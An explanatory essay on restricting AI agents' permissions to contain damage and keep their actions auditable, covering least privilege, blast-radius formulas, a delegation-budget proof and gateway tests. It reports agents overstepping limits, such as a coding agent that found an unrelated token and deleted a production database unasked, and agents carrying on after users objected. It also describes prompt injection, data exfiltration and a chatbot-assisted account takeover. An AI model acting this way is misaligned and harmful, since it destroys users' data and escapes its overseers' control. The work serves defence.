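# Limiting the authority of AI systems to contain damage and make their actions auditable

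## Why limit what an AI system is allowed to do

Limiting an AI system's authority means deciding which accounts, tools and data it can reach, and keeping that set small. Engineers have applied the same rule to ordinary programs since the 1970s. It has become relevant to AI because companies now run models as agents. An agent is an AI model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out through a tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action.

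A shop might use an AI agent to answer customers, one of whom writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy and uses the payment system to refund £30 to the customer's card. It needs a key to the payment system to issue the refund. The agent's *authority* is everything that this key and its other logins and connections permit it to do. Authority is separate from skill. Any current model can write a database command that deletes all the shop's orders, but it cannot run that command without a login to the database.

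The model might misread the returns policy, or a customer might paste in a fake note from the manager telling the agent to refund the last thousand orders. (Security researchers call the second case *prompt injection*, where text an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions.) The *blast radius* of a failure is everything it can damage before something outside the failing part stops it. If the key allows refunds of any size to any card, the blast radius is roughly the shop's bank balance. Suppose instead that the payment system pays at most £100 per order, pays only the card that bought the goods, and freezes after 200 refunds until a person checks them. The shop can then lose at most £20,000 before the freeze, and the money goes to its own customers.

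*Auditability* is the extent to which someone else can establish from records what the agent did, on whose authority, and with what effect. For example, an accountant who later finds 200 unusual refunds will want to know which conversation led to each one, whether the agent or an employee issued it, and where the money went.

The shop can write its £100 ceiling into the agent's instructions ("never refund more than £100"), or it can program the payment system to reject larger amounts. The instruction is a *behavioural safeguard*, which works only if some judgement is correct. Programming the payment system creates a *structural limit*, which holds whatever the model decides. A second AI model that reads each proposed refund and flags suspicious ones is also a behavioural safeguard, even though it sits outside the agent, because a well-made message may fool it too.

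At the end of May 2026, intruders took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, which had the power to reset passwords. Instructions for getting the assistant to add a new email address to somebody else's account spread on Telegram, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported, and over one weekend intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. In The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*, the analyst Rebecca Wettemann described the general fear as an AI that runs off at night "refunding a bunch of transactions". Meta could not have removed the assistant's power to reset passwords without ending that part of the service. According to The Next Web, the assistant lacked a reliable way to verify who was asking.

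### Two reasons from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of the rule in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, *least privilege*, requires every program and every user to work with only the privileges the job needs. Its main benefit, they wrote, is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". And if someone later asks whether a privilege was misused, "the number of programs that must be audited is minimized".

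By "audited", Saltzer and Schroeder meant inspecting the programs that could have misused a privilege. An investigator looking into an improper refund has to inspect twelve programs if twelve can issue refunds, but only one if just one can. This benefit doesn't require a log. People who make the audit argument for AI agents today mostly have in mind a record of actions, and Saltzer and Schroeder were lukewarm about records in their 1975 paper. They discussed "compromise recording", which means reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it, and compared it to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, so that a thief can get the papers but leaves visible damage. They said computer systems rarely used this method because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the stored traces.

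Another principle on their list, *complete mediation*, matters more to the modern argument. It requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, which in turn requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The component that makes these checks, which engineers now call an enforcement point, can both refuse requests and record them. In the shop, the payment system would be the enforcement point, provided that every refund has to go through it.

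### The same reasons, restated for agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents lists least privilege first among ten principles. Under this principle, developers should limit an agent's capabilities to the minimum for its current task and adjust them as the task changes, "limiting the impact of compromised or misbehaving agents". Any wider access should need explicit authorisation. The report describes least privilege as one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus, though not yet an enforceable regulation, and calls its own findings exploratory.

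The companion report treats auditability and traceable identity (the ability to tell which agent acted and on whose behalf) as separate principles. Auditability has its own methods, such as tamper-evident logs. The Singapore Consensus therefore endorses limited authority and good records without deriving one from the other. That seems logically right, because a company could keep complete logs of an agent with unlimited authority, or tightly restrict an agent without logging its actions.

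Microsoft, which sells identity and access software, links containment and auditability more closely in guidance from July 2026. It wants each agent to have its own identity with a named owner, narrow roles built around tasks, an approved set of tools, and records that let people quickly answer "what happened, under what authority, and what changed?" The guidance also describes how organisations drift away from this. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Then the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, somebody grants more write access than the fix requires, and nobody reviews the permissions afterwards. After an incident, the logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call or whether it fell within the intended scope. The investigation stalls because the team never decided whether the agent acts as itself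 or on behalf of a user.

The 1975 point about suspects also applies to logs. An entry that reads "refund issued by support account" does little to show who issued the refund if the agent, three employees and a nightly script all share that account.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, states: "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce." In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps using permissions that nobody rechecks, and the attacker gets into neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

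### What has to be true for limits to contain damage

Stated as an argument, the case about damage needs four premises:

- Nobody can rule out failures, however good the model.
- What a failure can damage depends on the agent's authority.
- The limits hold when the model errs or an attacker steers it.
- The damage avoided is worth the usefulness lost.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

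*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument that failures cannot be ruled out. When a shop uses an AI agent to serve customers, the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any document the agent retrieves all reach the model as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Labels that mark a passage as coming from the shop are also tokens, so an attacker can type them. Because any sign of a passage's source can be forged, the model has to infer the source from the content, and it can be wrong. Bhattarai and Vu compare this to attacks in which people typed database commands into web forms. Developers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database through separate channels, not by making the database better at guessing which was which.

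They present the conclusion as a theorem, but the proof sketch more or less assumes the important step, that an attacker who works in the same text can always find some input that crosses a learned boundary. The argument supports the claim that training alone gives no guarantee. It doesn't establish how often a given model will fail, which matters a good deal to a shop whose worst case is a few wrong refunds. *aiAuthZ* (2026) offers some more practical support with measurements in which one model refused an attack that another executed, and the most expensive model was not the safest. A model can also misread a returns policy without an attacker.

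An AI system's authority limits the damage it can do, almost by definition, but only if all of that authority is counted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as what one mistake or compromise can reach "before a new authorization decision is required". Its inventory covers credentials, file permissions, network routes, delegated tokens and any service that will act on the agent's request. A list of the tools named in the agent's instructions misses much of this. For example, the refund agent may have no access to customers' bank details but still be able to email a colleague in finance who changes them on request. Microsoft similarly notes that separate permissions for email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can each look harmless but together allow actions that nobody approved as a whole.

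An agent can also do harm with authority it is supposed to have. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design does not stop a user with permission to send email from sending harmful email. They claim only that the system will not execute forbidden actions. That guarantee would not cover the Instagram takeovers, because the assistant used a power that Meta had meant it to have.

The choice between structural and behavioural protection matters most for whether the limits hold. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools. When only the prompt told the agents what to avoid, the rate of unauthorised calls was between 48.5 and 68.5 per cent. A list of allowed tools in the prompt reduced it to between 4 and 37 per cent. When the proxy hid the other tools altogether, the rate was zero. That zero is nearly guaranteed by the design, since an agent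 can hardly call a tool that the proxy withholds. The other two results are more informative because they indicate how much protection an organisation loses by putting its rule where the model can ignore it.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) replayed the same model-produced request against a service with task-specific limits and against the same service without them, so variation in the model's answers could not explain any difference in outcome. The models sometimes requested actions outside their authority, but the limited services executed none of these violations in the sample. The paper describes these zeros as "observed results, not guarantees". Its extension to AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents under attack, covered only six hand-picked tasks, and the agents did little useful work on them.

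A limit also has to be enforced somewhere that the failure cannot affect. Many defences run in the same process as the agent, or among components that an attacker can influence through the model, and *aiAuthZ* points out that a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too. In the shop, the payment service should therefore apply the ceiling, because the agent may be able to edit a ceiling in its own code.

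*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) distinguishes between making a policy violation unlikely and making it impossible. Part of its reasoning rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A checker that predicts whether an arbitrary program will ever break a policy must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer. A gate that checks one structured request, such as a £30 refund on order 4417, has the much easier task of deciding whether this agent may make that request. However, the gate does not check whether a customer's claim that the item was broken is true.

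McCann also considers a monitor that covers 99 per cent of the routes by which an agent can act. Over *n* independent actions, the chance that at least one falls in the gap is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after 100 actions and 99.996 per cent after 1,000. This result depends heavily on the actions being independent. A refund agent uses the same two or three tools all day, so its ordinary actions probably fall all inside the monitor's coverage or all outside it. An unmonitored action also need not be harmful. But an attacker looks for the gap on purpose, which makes the risk greater than the formula suggests.

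Behavioural safeguards are still useful. *Subjects, Not Authors* notes that a production system prompt and the software around the model can cut the model's measured propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and there is a serious case for relying on good judgement and good monitors. But a hundredfold cut makes the shop lose money less often without reducing the largest possible loss. Structural limits can cap that loss, but McCann concedes that they enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. If somebody types a ceiling of £10,000 instead of £100, the payment system will allow payments of up to £10,000.

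Limits on an agent's authority must prevent enough harm to justify the usefulness they take away. Barring an agent from issuing any refunds, for example, prevents improper refunds but also makes the agent useless for that task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that least privilege is both more important and harder to achieve for agents than for ordinary software, because people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to grant a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. The paper recommends that evaluators count wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented, but says that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so. A study that reports only blocked attacks cannot show whether the limits are worthwhile.

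### What has to be true for limits to help an audit

The audit argument for limiting an AI system's authority holds only if every action passes through a point that records it, the record is accurate, and somebody reads the record in time to act on it.

Limiting an agent's authority helps auditing most directly by leaving a single recorded path for its actions. If the refund agent can pay customers through the payment system and also through a web browser logged in to the shop's bank, the payment system's log misses the payments made through the browser. McCann gives an example of an agent with tools for email, database queries and web browsing. A filter checks its outgoing emails but nothing filters the browser, so the agent leaks sensitive data by putting it into a web address and opening the page. Removing the browser stops this leak and removes the unrecorded path.

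Making a log accurate is harder than making it complete. An ordinary log comes from a separate piece of software, which can miss events or fall out of date as the system around it changes. McCann proposes that the component that performs each action also write the record, so that the two cannot diverge. This helps, but they can still diverge when an action finishes elsewhere. For example, the payment system can correctly record that it sent a refund which the customer's bank then rejects. Accurate entries can also mislead. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a tool that a procurement agent uses and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity. The logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Microsoft warns about a simpler mistake, logging only the model's written replies, which produces a trail that "looks present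 but is useless for forensics".

Auditing an AI system depends partly on people reading its logs in time, and limiting the system's authority helps least with that part. The six agencies note that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs tend to be huge, repetitive and loosely structured. Narrow authority can also make the logs harder to interpret. In a case the agencies describe, planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a limited scope, jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. The logs are fragmented, which makes it difficult to determine which agent or design choice caused the error. Similarly, a shop that splits its refund agent into four confined agents limits the damage each can do, but must then combine four partial records to explain a single refund.

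### Arguments from design alone

Much of the recent writing argues that a system is safe based on its design, without testing it. Bhattarai and Vu do set targets for testing: no forbidden actions executed in prompt injection tests, fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions blocked, less than a 10 per cent drop in completed tasks, and a median delay under 50 milliseconds per decision. They report no results against these targets. Their guarantee covers only actions that pass through the gate, and it holds only if the gate's code is correct.

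*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes a design intended both to contain damage and to make agents' actions auditable. Every operation has a written contract, and separate verifiers test its conditions before and after the agent acts. The structural checks use no language model. Each verifier handles exactly one contract, so ElBendary infers that a compromised verifier can affect only that contract. Execution logs are supposed to make the process auditable, but several of the supporting arguments assume that no agent can tamper with those logs. The only case study is a walkthrough, on paper, of a résumé-screening process. As of August 2026, ElBendary concluded that prototypes and adversarial tests were still needed to find out how well the constraints work and how much they reduce performance.

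## Measuring how much damage one failure can do

To test whether a limit works, someone first has to work out how much damage the agent could do without it. That means listing everything the agent can reach, then estimating the harm it could do there before anyone stops it.

### Listing what the agent can reach

In spring 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental firms. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway hosted the database. According to its report of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a single request, which immediately deleted the storage volume. Railway also issues tokens limited to one project, but this one covered everything in the account. PocketOS had created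 it for routine work on domain names, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

A list of that agent's tools would probably have read "edit files" and "run commands", with no mention of a database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak's monograph of August 2026, discusses what appears to be the same incident. The token was part of the agent's authority even if no instruction mentioned it. For a shop's refund agent, an inventory along Jarmak's lines might turn up the following:

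| What to list | What the refund agent might turn out to have |
|---|---|
| Credentials | A key to the whole payment account, which a developer left in a settings file |
| Files | A folder where another program saves the full customer list every night |
| Network routes | An open connection to the server that handles bank transfers |
| Tools | Fourteen tools on a server where it needs only "issue refund" |
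| Delegated tokens | A manager's email login, lent to it for one message and never withdrawn |
| Services that act for it | A finance assistant that changes bank details on request |

Tools are easy to undercount because one login often gives access to many of them. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which a server offers a set of tools. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that the protocol has no separate check for each tool, so an agent that logs in to issue refunds can also use every other tool on the server. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a longer inventory of what an agent can reach, including browser sessions, cloud accounts, code repositories, stored memory and physical devices. A single task can involve several of these, as when a coding agent saves a file to a repository and triggers an automatic release to the company's cloud servers.

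Permissions that lead to further permissions take the most work to trace. In Jarmak's example, an agent cannot delete a backup directly but may be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the policy that controls who holds that role, read a stored administrator's token, or ask an unrestricted helper service to delete the backup. Whoever draws up the inventory has to list everything the agent can use or change, then everything those things can use or change, and continue until nothing new turns up.

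*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends this search to other agents. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as influence in both directions, because an agent that only receives tasks can still send back a result containing a prompt injection. This method deliberately overcounts influence, since a path between two agents doesn't mean the second would obey the first.

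No inventory is certain to be complete. Parisel cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that when users can pass permissions on or change them, it is generally hard to decide whether someone could ever acquire a particular right. Restricting how permissions can change makes this easier, which is a reason to keep the rules for changing them simple.

Jarmak recommends testing the boundary on the running system. A tester uses the agent's ordinary login to attempt a forbidden action and confirms that the database or payment system itself rejects it. The tester also uses the temporary login for approved changes to confirm that the approved action succeeds and that neighbouring destructive actions fail. The result applies only to the configuration tested, so the test needs repeating after a change to any role or tool.

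### A definition, and a proof about delegation

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines blast radius in a way that software can check before each action. The setting is a chain of delegation, in which a person gives a task to an agent, the agent passes part of it to a sub-agent, and so on. Muruaga calls each member of the chain a principal, *p*. In slightly simplified notation, the largest set of resources that *p* can reach is:

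reach(*p*) = *R*(*p*) ∩ { *r* : blast(*r*) ≤ *C*(*p*) − *U*(*p*) }

- *R*(*p*) is the set of resources that *p* has permission to use, such as a calendar or a database.
- *r* is any one resource, and blast(*r*) is a score from 0 to 1 for how much damage its misuse could do. The organisation sets the scores in advance, and they are the same for everyone in the chain.
- *C*(*p*) is the ceiling on the total score that *p* may use up.
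- *U*(*p*) is how much the chain has already used up by the time it gets to *p*.
- The symbol ∩ means "the overlap of", so a resource has to meet both conditions.

In words, *p* can reach a resource if *p* has permission to use it and the resource's score fits within the remaining budget. Muruaga's illustrative scores include 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database. An agent with a ceiling of 1 and permission to use all four can at first reach any of them. After it opens a customer record, it has 0.28 left, and only the calendar entry still fits.

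The theorem states that a sub-agent can never reach anything that its delegator can't. The proof takes one step of the chain at a time:

1. The system computes the sub-agent's permitted resources as the overlap between the delegator's resources and those of the sub-agent's own role. An overlap can't contain anything new.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the delegator's.
3. The sub-agent's used budget starts from the delegator's total and can only rise.
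4. From steps 2 and 3, the sub-agent's remaining budget is no larger than the delegator's. Any resource that fits into the smaller remainder also fits into the larger one.
5. Both of the sub-agent's conditions are therefore at least as strict as the delegator's, so its reachable set lies inside the delegator's. The same reasoning covers the next delegation, and by induction the whole chain.

Step 3 is what Muruaga means by cumulative accounting, and the proof fails without it. Suppose the agent with 0.28 left delegates to a sub-agent with the same permissions and the same ceiling of 1. If the sub-agent's account starts at zero, it can open the production database, which the delegator no longer can, so an agent could get around its budget by delegating. If the sub-agent inherits the 0.72 already used, it too can reach only the calendar entry.

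The theorem covers a single chain of delegation, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes delegation that also branches and merges. Suppose the agent with 0.28 left starts ten sub-agents at once. Each inherits the 0.72 already used and may use 0.28 more, so together they could use 2.8 while the theorem still holds for each one. To prevent this, all ten have to share one counter. Muruaga's design keeps one budget for the whole session, which may have the same effect, but the proof doesn't require a shared counter.

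The bound also doesn't shrink along a chain of delegation if each sub-agent receives everything its delegator has, so the tenth agent can do as much damage as the first. Muruaga's suggested default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each step, which lowers it from 1 to about 0.34 after three steps. A gateway's accounts include only the actions that pass through it. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a gateway in front of Railway's official tools would not have stopped it.

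Parisel also uses the term "blast radius", but for the distance between two actions in an organisation's hierarchy, weighted by how sensitive the resources are. Two resources in the same project are close together, and two that share only the company are far apart. This distance helps to find agents whose permissions span departments, but it doesn't measure damage. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource.

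### A ceiling on loss

Where the harm has a price, a simpler estimate avoids scores altogether:

ceiling on loss = value per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped

A large retailer's agent that can refund up to $5,000 at a time and issue 600 refunds an hour could pay out as much as $12 million if it goes wrong and nobody stops it for four hours.

| Largest refund | Refunds per hour | Hours until stopped | Ceiling on loss |
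|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 600 | 4 | $12,000,000 |
| $5,000 | 600 | 0.5 | $1,500,000 |
| $100 | 20 | 4 | $8,000 |
| $100 | 20 | 0.5 | $1,000 |

Tightening the limits on size and rate together cuts the maximum loss by a factor of 1,500, and stopping the agent after half an hour cuts it by another factor of eight. Stopping the agent that quickly without tightening the other two limits still leaves $1.5 million at risk. These figures are for one agent, and several copies could fail at the same time.

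The retailer can look up the first two factors in its settings. The third depends on how quickly someone notices the problem, works out which agent is causing it and cuts off that agent's access. Good records can speed up each of these steps, so they can reduce damage as well as explain it.

Problems can go unnoticed for longer than the four hours assumed here. Railway suffered an ordinary break-in in October 2026, unrelated to the PocketOS deletion. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the first exploit came at 07:28 and Railway's engineers became aware of the intruder at 13:58, six and a half hours later. At the retailer's original settings, a failure lasting that long would cost $19.5 million. In 38 of the 152 cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, nobody noticed an error before it affected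 later actions or other people.

Objecting to an agent's actions may not stop it either. In 25 of the same study's 42 failures to intervene with less autonomous agents, the agent carried on or did something worse after the user objected. So "hours until stopped" has to be counted until someone removes the agent's access.

Sometimes an agent does damage too quickly for any record of its actions to help. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a developer's allegation that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, it would have deleted about 28,000 of them by the time an alert reached someone after one minute. When an agent acts this fast, the only remaining option is to limit how much it can do and how quickly.

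*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, gives a formula for the share of harm that monitoring prevents. The formula multiplies the chance of detecting a failure, the chance of intervening in time after detection, and the chance that a timely intervention contains the failure. With chances of 90, 50 and 80 per cent, monitoring prevents 36 per cent of the harm. If nobody can intervene in time, monitoring prevents none, however good the detection is. The formula assumes that contained failures do no harm and that the failures people miss are no worse than the ones they catch. The second assumption is doubtful when an attacker is trying to stay hidden.

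### Worst case and expected loss

The $12 million is a worst case. The expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. If the retailer puts the chance of the $12 million failure at 2 per cent a year, its expected loss from that failure is $240,000 a year. A more reliable model that halves the chance also halves the expected loss, but a single failure can still cost $12 million.

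A limit can also greatly reduce the worst possible loss while barely changing the expected loss. Suppose the big failure has a one-in-a-million chance each year, but the agent misjudges 1,000 ordinary claims a year at $40 each. The expected loss is $40,012 a year, of which $12 comes from the big failure. Cutting the ceiling from $12 million to $8,000 saves the retailer about $12 a year on average, because every $40 mistake still fits under the $100 limit.

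Srivastava describes how monitoring can lower the expected loss without reducing the damage in a severe scenario. The staff who respond to alerts may handle isolated failures well but run out of capacity when one cause triggers many at once. The framework therefore includes a "stressed loss", which is the damage in a stated severe but plausible scenario, with no probability attached.

Companies that insure against such losses need both figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that when two risks have the same expected loss, the insurer must hold much more capital for the one whose losses vary more. Rare disasters can also make up most of the expected loss if they are severe enough, so an average that leaves them out would be wrong.

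Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for loans. Expected harm is roughly the probability of a harmful action, multiplied by its severity and by the blast radius. The authors, who work at the Federal Reserve, include permissions that the agent holds but never uses, much as a bank counts credit that a customer has not yet drawn, since an attacker may use them. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ. For a one-in-a-thousand chance per step, this gives 9.5 per cent over 100 steps and 18.1 per cent over 200. (Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth as faster than proportional, but by their own formula doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the risk.)

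*h* is hard to estimate. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) bases its loss estimates on cyber and software incidents, but does not treat them as direct evidence of how often AI agents cause insurance claims. Testing requires many trials. By Srivastava's figures, an agent must complete 2,995 independent trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, an agent that acts 600 times an hour would still fail every 100 minutes on average.

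The maximum loss is the more reliable of the two figures because calculating it doesn't require estimating a probability. But a retailer that relied on it alone could spend heavily to prevent a one-in-a-million failure while losing $40,000 a year to ordinary errors.

### Harms that the formula handles badly

"Value per action" is of little use when the harm is a leak, because one query can copy an entire customer table. A read-only login prevents deletion but not copying, since, as Jarmak notes, anything the agent can read may leave through its output. A leak may also cause losses later and elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues report that the intruder in the October break-in at Railway obtained and decrypted secrets from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. Stolen keys were then used for roughly $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, as TechRadar reported in November 2026. Expelling an intruder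 doesn't cancel a stolen key, so for leaks the time counted in the formula continues after the break-in ends.

A bank can hold capital against bad loans because money can replace lost money, but some actions cannot be undone. As Nagaraj and Lee point out, no reserve can un-leak a dataset. They prove that no budget for detecting and repairing damage can bring irreversible harm within an acceptable limit. The proof assumes that no review can catch an irreversible action before it takes effect. It would not apply to a company whose approval process reliably held up such actions, because that company would be preventing the harm.

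It can also be hard to tell beforehand which actions are irreversible. Until the PocketOS incident, customers who deleted a storage volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately. According to Jarmak's account of the incident, the backups were unrecoverable, but Railway says it has since restored all the data. A worst-case estimate made on the afternoon of the incident would have been too high, though PocketOS could hardly have counted on the recovery.

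The refund calculation counts only the retailer's money. When PocketOS lost its database, car-rental firms that had never dealt with the agent were relying on the reservations in it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* mentions that the news app NewsBreak used AI to publish a story about a Christmas Day murder that never happened, and local police had to deny it publicly. Third parties can suffer even when nothing fails, for example if a refund agent applies an unfair returns policy exactly as written. Srivastava puts such harm in a separate category because there is no failure whose probability can be estimated.

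Muruaga scores resources so that such harms count against a single budget, but people have to choose the scores. Muruaga's default gives 40 per cent of the weight to how many people or systems the damage would affect, 40 per cent to how hard it is to reverse, and 20 per cent to how sensitive the data is. Sending an external email then scores 0.78 and opening a customer's personal record scores 0.72. With equal weights, the email drops to 0.73 and the record rises to 0.77. An agent with 0.75 left in its budget could therefore open the record but not send the email under the default weights, and the reverse under equal weights. The theorem holds in both cases because it requires only that the scores be the same along the whole chain.

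Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between a leaked record, a lost dollar and a breach of regulations, and that fixing one hides a value judgement inside a constant. Srivastava instead records each kind of harm separately, with its severity, reach, duration and reversibility, and refuses to add the harms together. This hides less of the judgement, but a gateway that has to accept or refuse a request within milliseconds can't weigh twelve categories of harm. Someone still has to turn those categories into limits the gateway can apply.

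## Granting only the permissions a task needs

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the shop's agent proposes to refund £30 on order 4417. So far the refund is only text. In Muruaga's design, the proposal goes to a gateway, which is the enforcement point between the agent and the shop's systems. The gateway holds a signed record of what the agent may do in this session, which the agent cannot edit. It lets the refund through only if all of the following are true:

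1. The request comes from an agent that the gateway can identify as part of this session.
2. The agent's permissions cover refunds, this order and this class of data.
3. The refund does not complete a banned combination with something the agent did earlier.
4. The refund fits what remains of the session's budgets, which cap the total blast radius score, the number of irreversible actions and several other totals.
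5. The request matches the current session and the current version of the rules, so nobody can replay an old one.
6. A person has approved the refund, if it scores above a threshold for irreversibility, blast radius and sensitivity. The approval works once, for exactly this refund.
7. The refund belongs to the task that somebody declared before the session started. A refund on another customer's order fails here even if the agent's general permissions cover it.

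The gateway also refuses if information is missing or if it cannot reach its evidence store. On a laptop with no other load, the whole check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of trials.

No step checks whether £30 is the right amount. Muruaga leaves the details of individual requests to other software, so the payment system still needs its own £100 limit.

### Permissions that expire with the task

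Many companies have no such record and instead give the agent a permanent API key, a password that one program uses to call another. The key usually gives access to everything the service offers. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by NIST, the US standards agency, warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file.

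*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The company's access system had no procedure for limiting a login to what one agent's job required, so the agents ran on service accounts with far more permissions than any task needed. Access reviews then found permissions that nobody could justify, which is a control failure in a regulated business even if no attack ever happens.

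NIST recommends having software issue a separate credential for each job. For the kettle, the shop could issue a token that permits one refund of up to £30 on order 4417, works only at the payment system and expires after five minutes. Standards for much of this already exist. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permissions this specific. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret that only its rightful holder has, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original permission along a chain of agents, are still under development.

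Microsoft recommends letting an agent's permissions expire but keeping its identity stable, which makes the agent easier to review over time and to shut off. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) had asked whether an agent's identity data should last for one task or stay fixed.

Giving a token an expiry date mainly protects against its theft. If a prompt injection steers the agent while the token is valid, even five minutes is enough time to do harm, and only the token's narrow scope limits the damage.

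Permissions should also narrow when one agent passes work to another. If the refund agent asks a second agent whether the courier reported damage, the second agent needs permission only to read one delivery report. Muruaga's gateway computes these narrower permissions automatically, using the overlap from the theorem on delegation. The second agent also inherits every banned combination that applies to the first.

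Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends narrowing token permissions in the same way. Bhushan also recommends never giving the model reusable credentials, and instead having a gateway attach a short-lived credential after a request passes its checks. Microsoft adds that every downstream service should check permissions again, because a single service that trusts every request it receives would undo the other services' checks.

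### Two permitted actions that add up to a leak

The shop's agent must read customer records to find orders and must send email to answer customers. An attacker who can steer it could make it read the records and email them out. A check that evaluates each request separately would allow both actions, because the agent has permission for each. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar weakness in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can connect to. Once the sandbox allows email, an injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message.

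Muruaga's gateway sorts every tool into an action type, such as "read confidential data" or "send outside the company", and keeps a list of the types the agent has used in the session. If the rules ban combining those two types, the agent can do either one in a session but not both.

Muruaga proves that this works if the list of banned pairs is complete, meaning that every harmful outcome requires both actions in at least one banned pair. An agent using only actions the gateway allowed could not reach such an outcome, because once the first action in a pair was on record, the gateway would refuse the second. The proof also requires the gateway to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise two sub-agents could each request one of the actions at the same moment, before either was recorded.

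An agent might leak information in three steps, by reading a confidential file, copying its contents into a new document and sending that document to someone inside the company who should not see it. A company can hardly ban reading a file and then messaging a colleague, because a lot of office work involves doing both. The gateway therefore also accepts rules that ban whole sequences of actions. It refuses any action that would complete a banned sequence, even if the agent did other things between the steps.

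Someone writes the list by naming the outcomes to prevent, finding the shortest sequence of actions that produces each one, and banning that sequence or a pair of actions within it. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. For its office setting, which has 32 tools, Muruaga banned seven pairs and eight longer sequences. This list scores 100 per cent on Muruaga's measure of coverage, which is the share of named outcomes that have a ban. The measure does not account for outcomes that nobody thought to name.

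Bans on types of action can block legitimate work. For example, the refund agent could not email a customer a confirmation after reading that customer's record. The declared task can lift the ban on a pair of actions before the session starts, but an attacker can then use an injection to make the agent send the record to somebody else, unless another rule limits the recipients. The list also resets each session, so an agent that can save data between sessions could read a file in one and send it in the next.

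### Testing the gateway with a compromised model

Most tests of a defence measure both whether an attack manipulates the model and whether the defence stops the attack. Muruaga tests the defence alone by simulating a model that the attack has already manipulated. The test software waits for the agent's first legitimate tool call, then inserts the benchmark's attack call. Muruaga did this for 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack in AgentDojo.

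| Setting | What the inserted call does | Attacks that succeed without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Emails data out | 90.0% | 0% |
| Office | Deletes files or emails | 48.8% | 5.0% |
| Office | Creates calendar events | 97.5% | 30.0% |
| Banking | Sends money | 75.0% | 0% |
| Banking | Changes a scheduled payment | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Banking | Changes the password | 87.5% | 0% |
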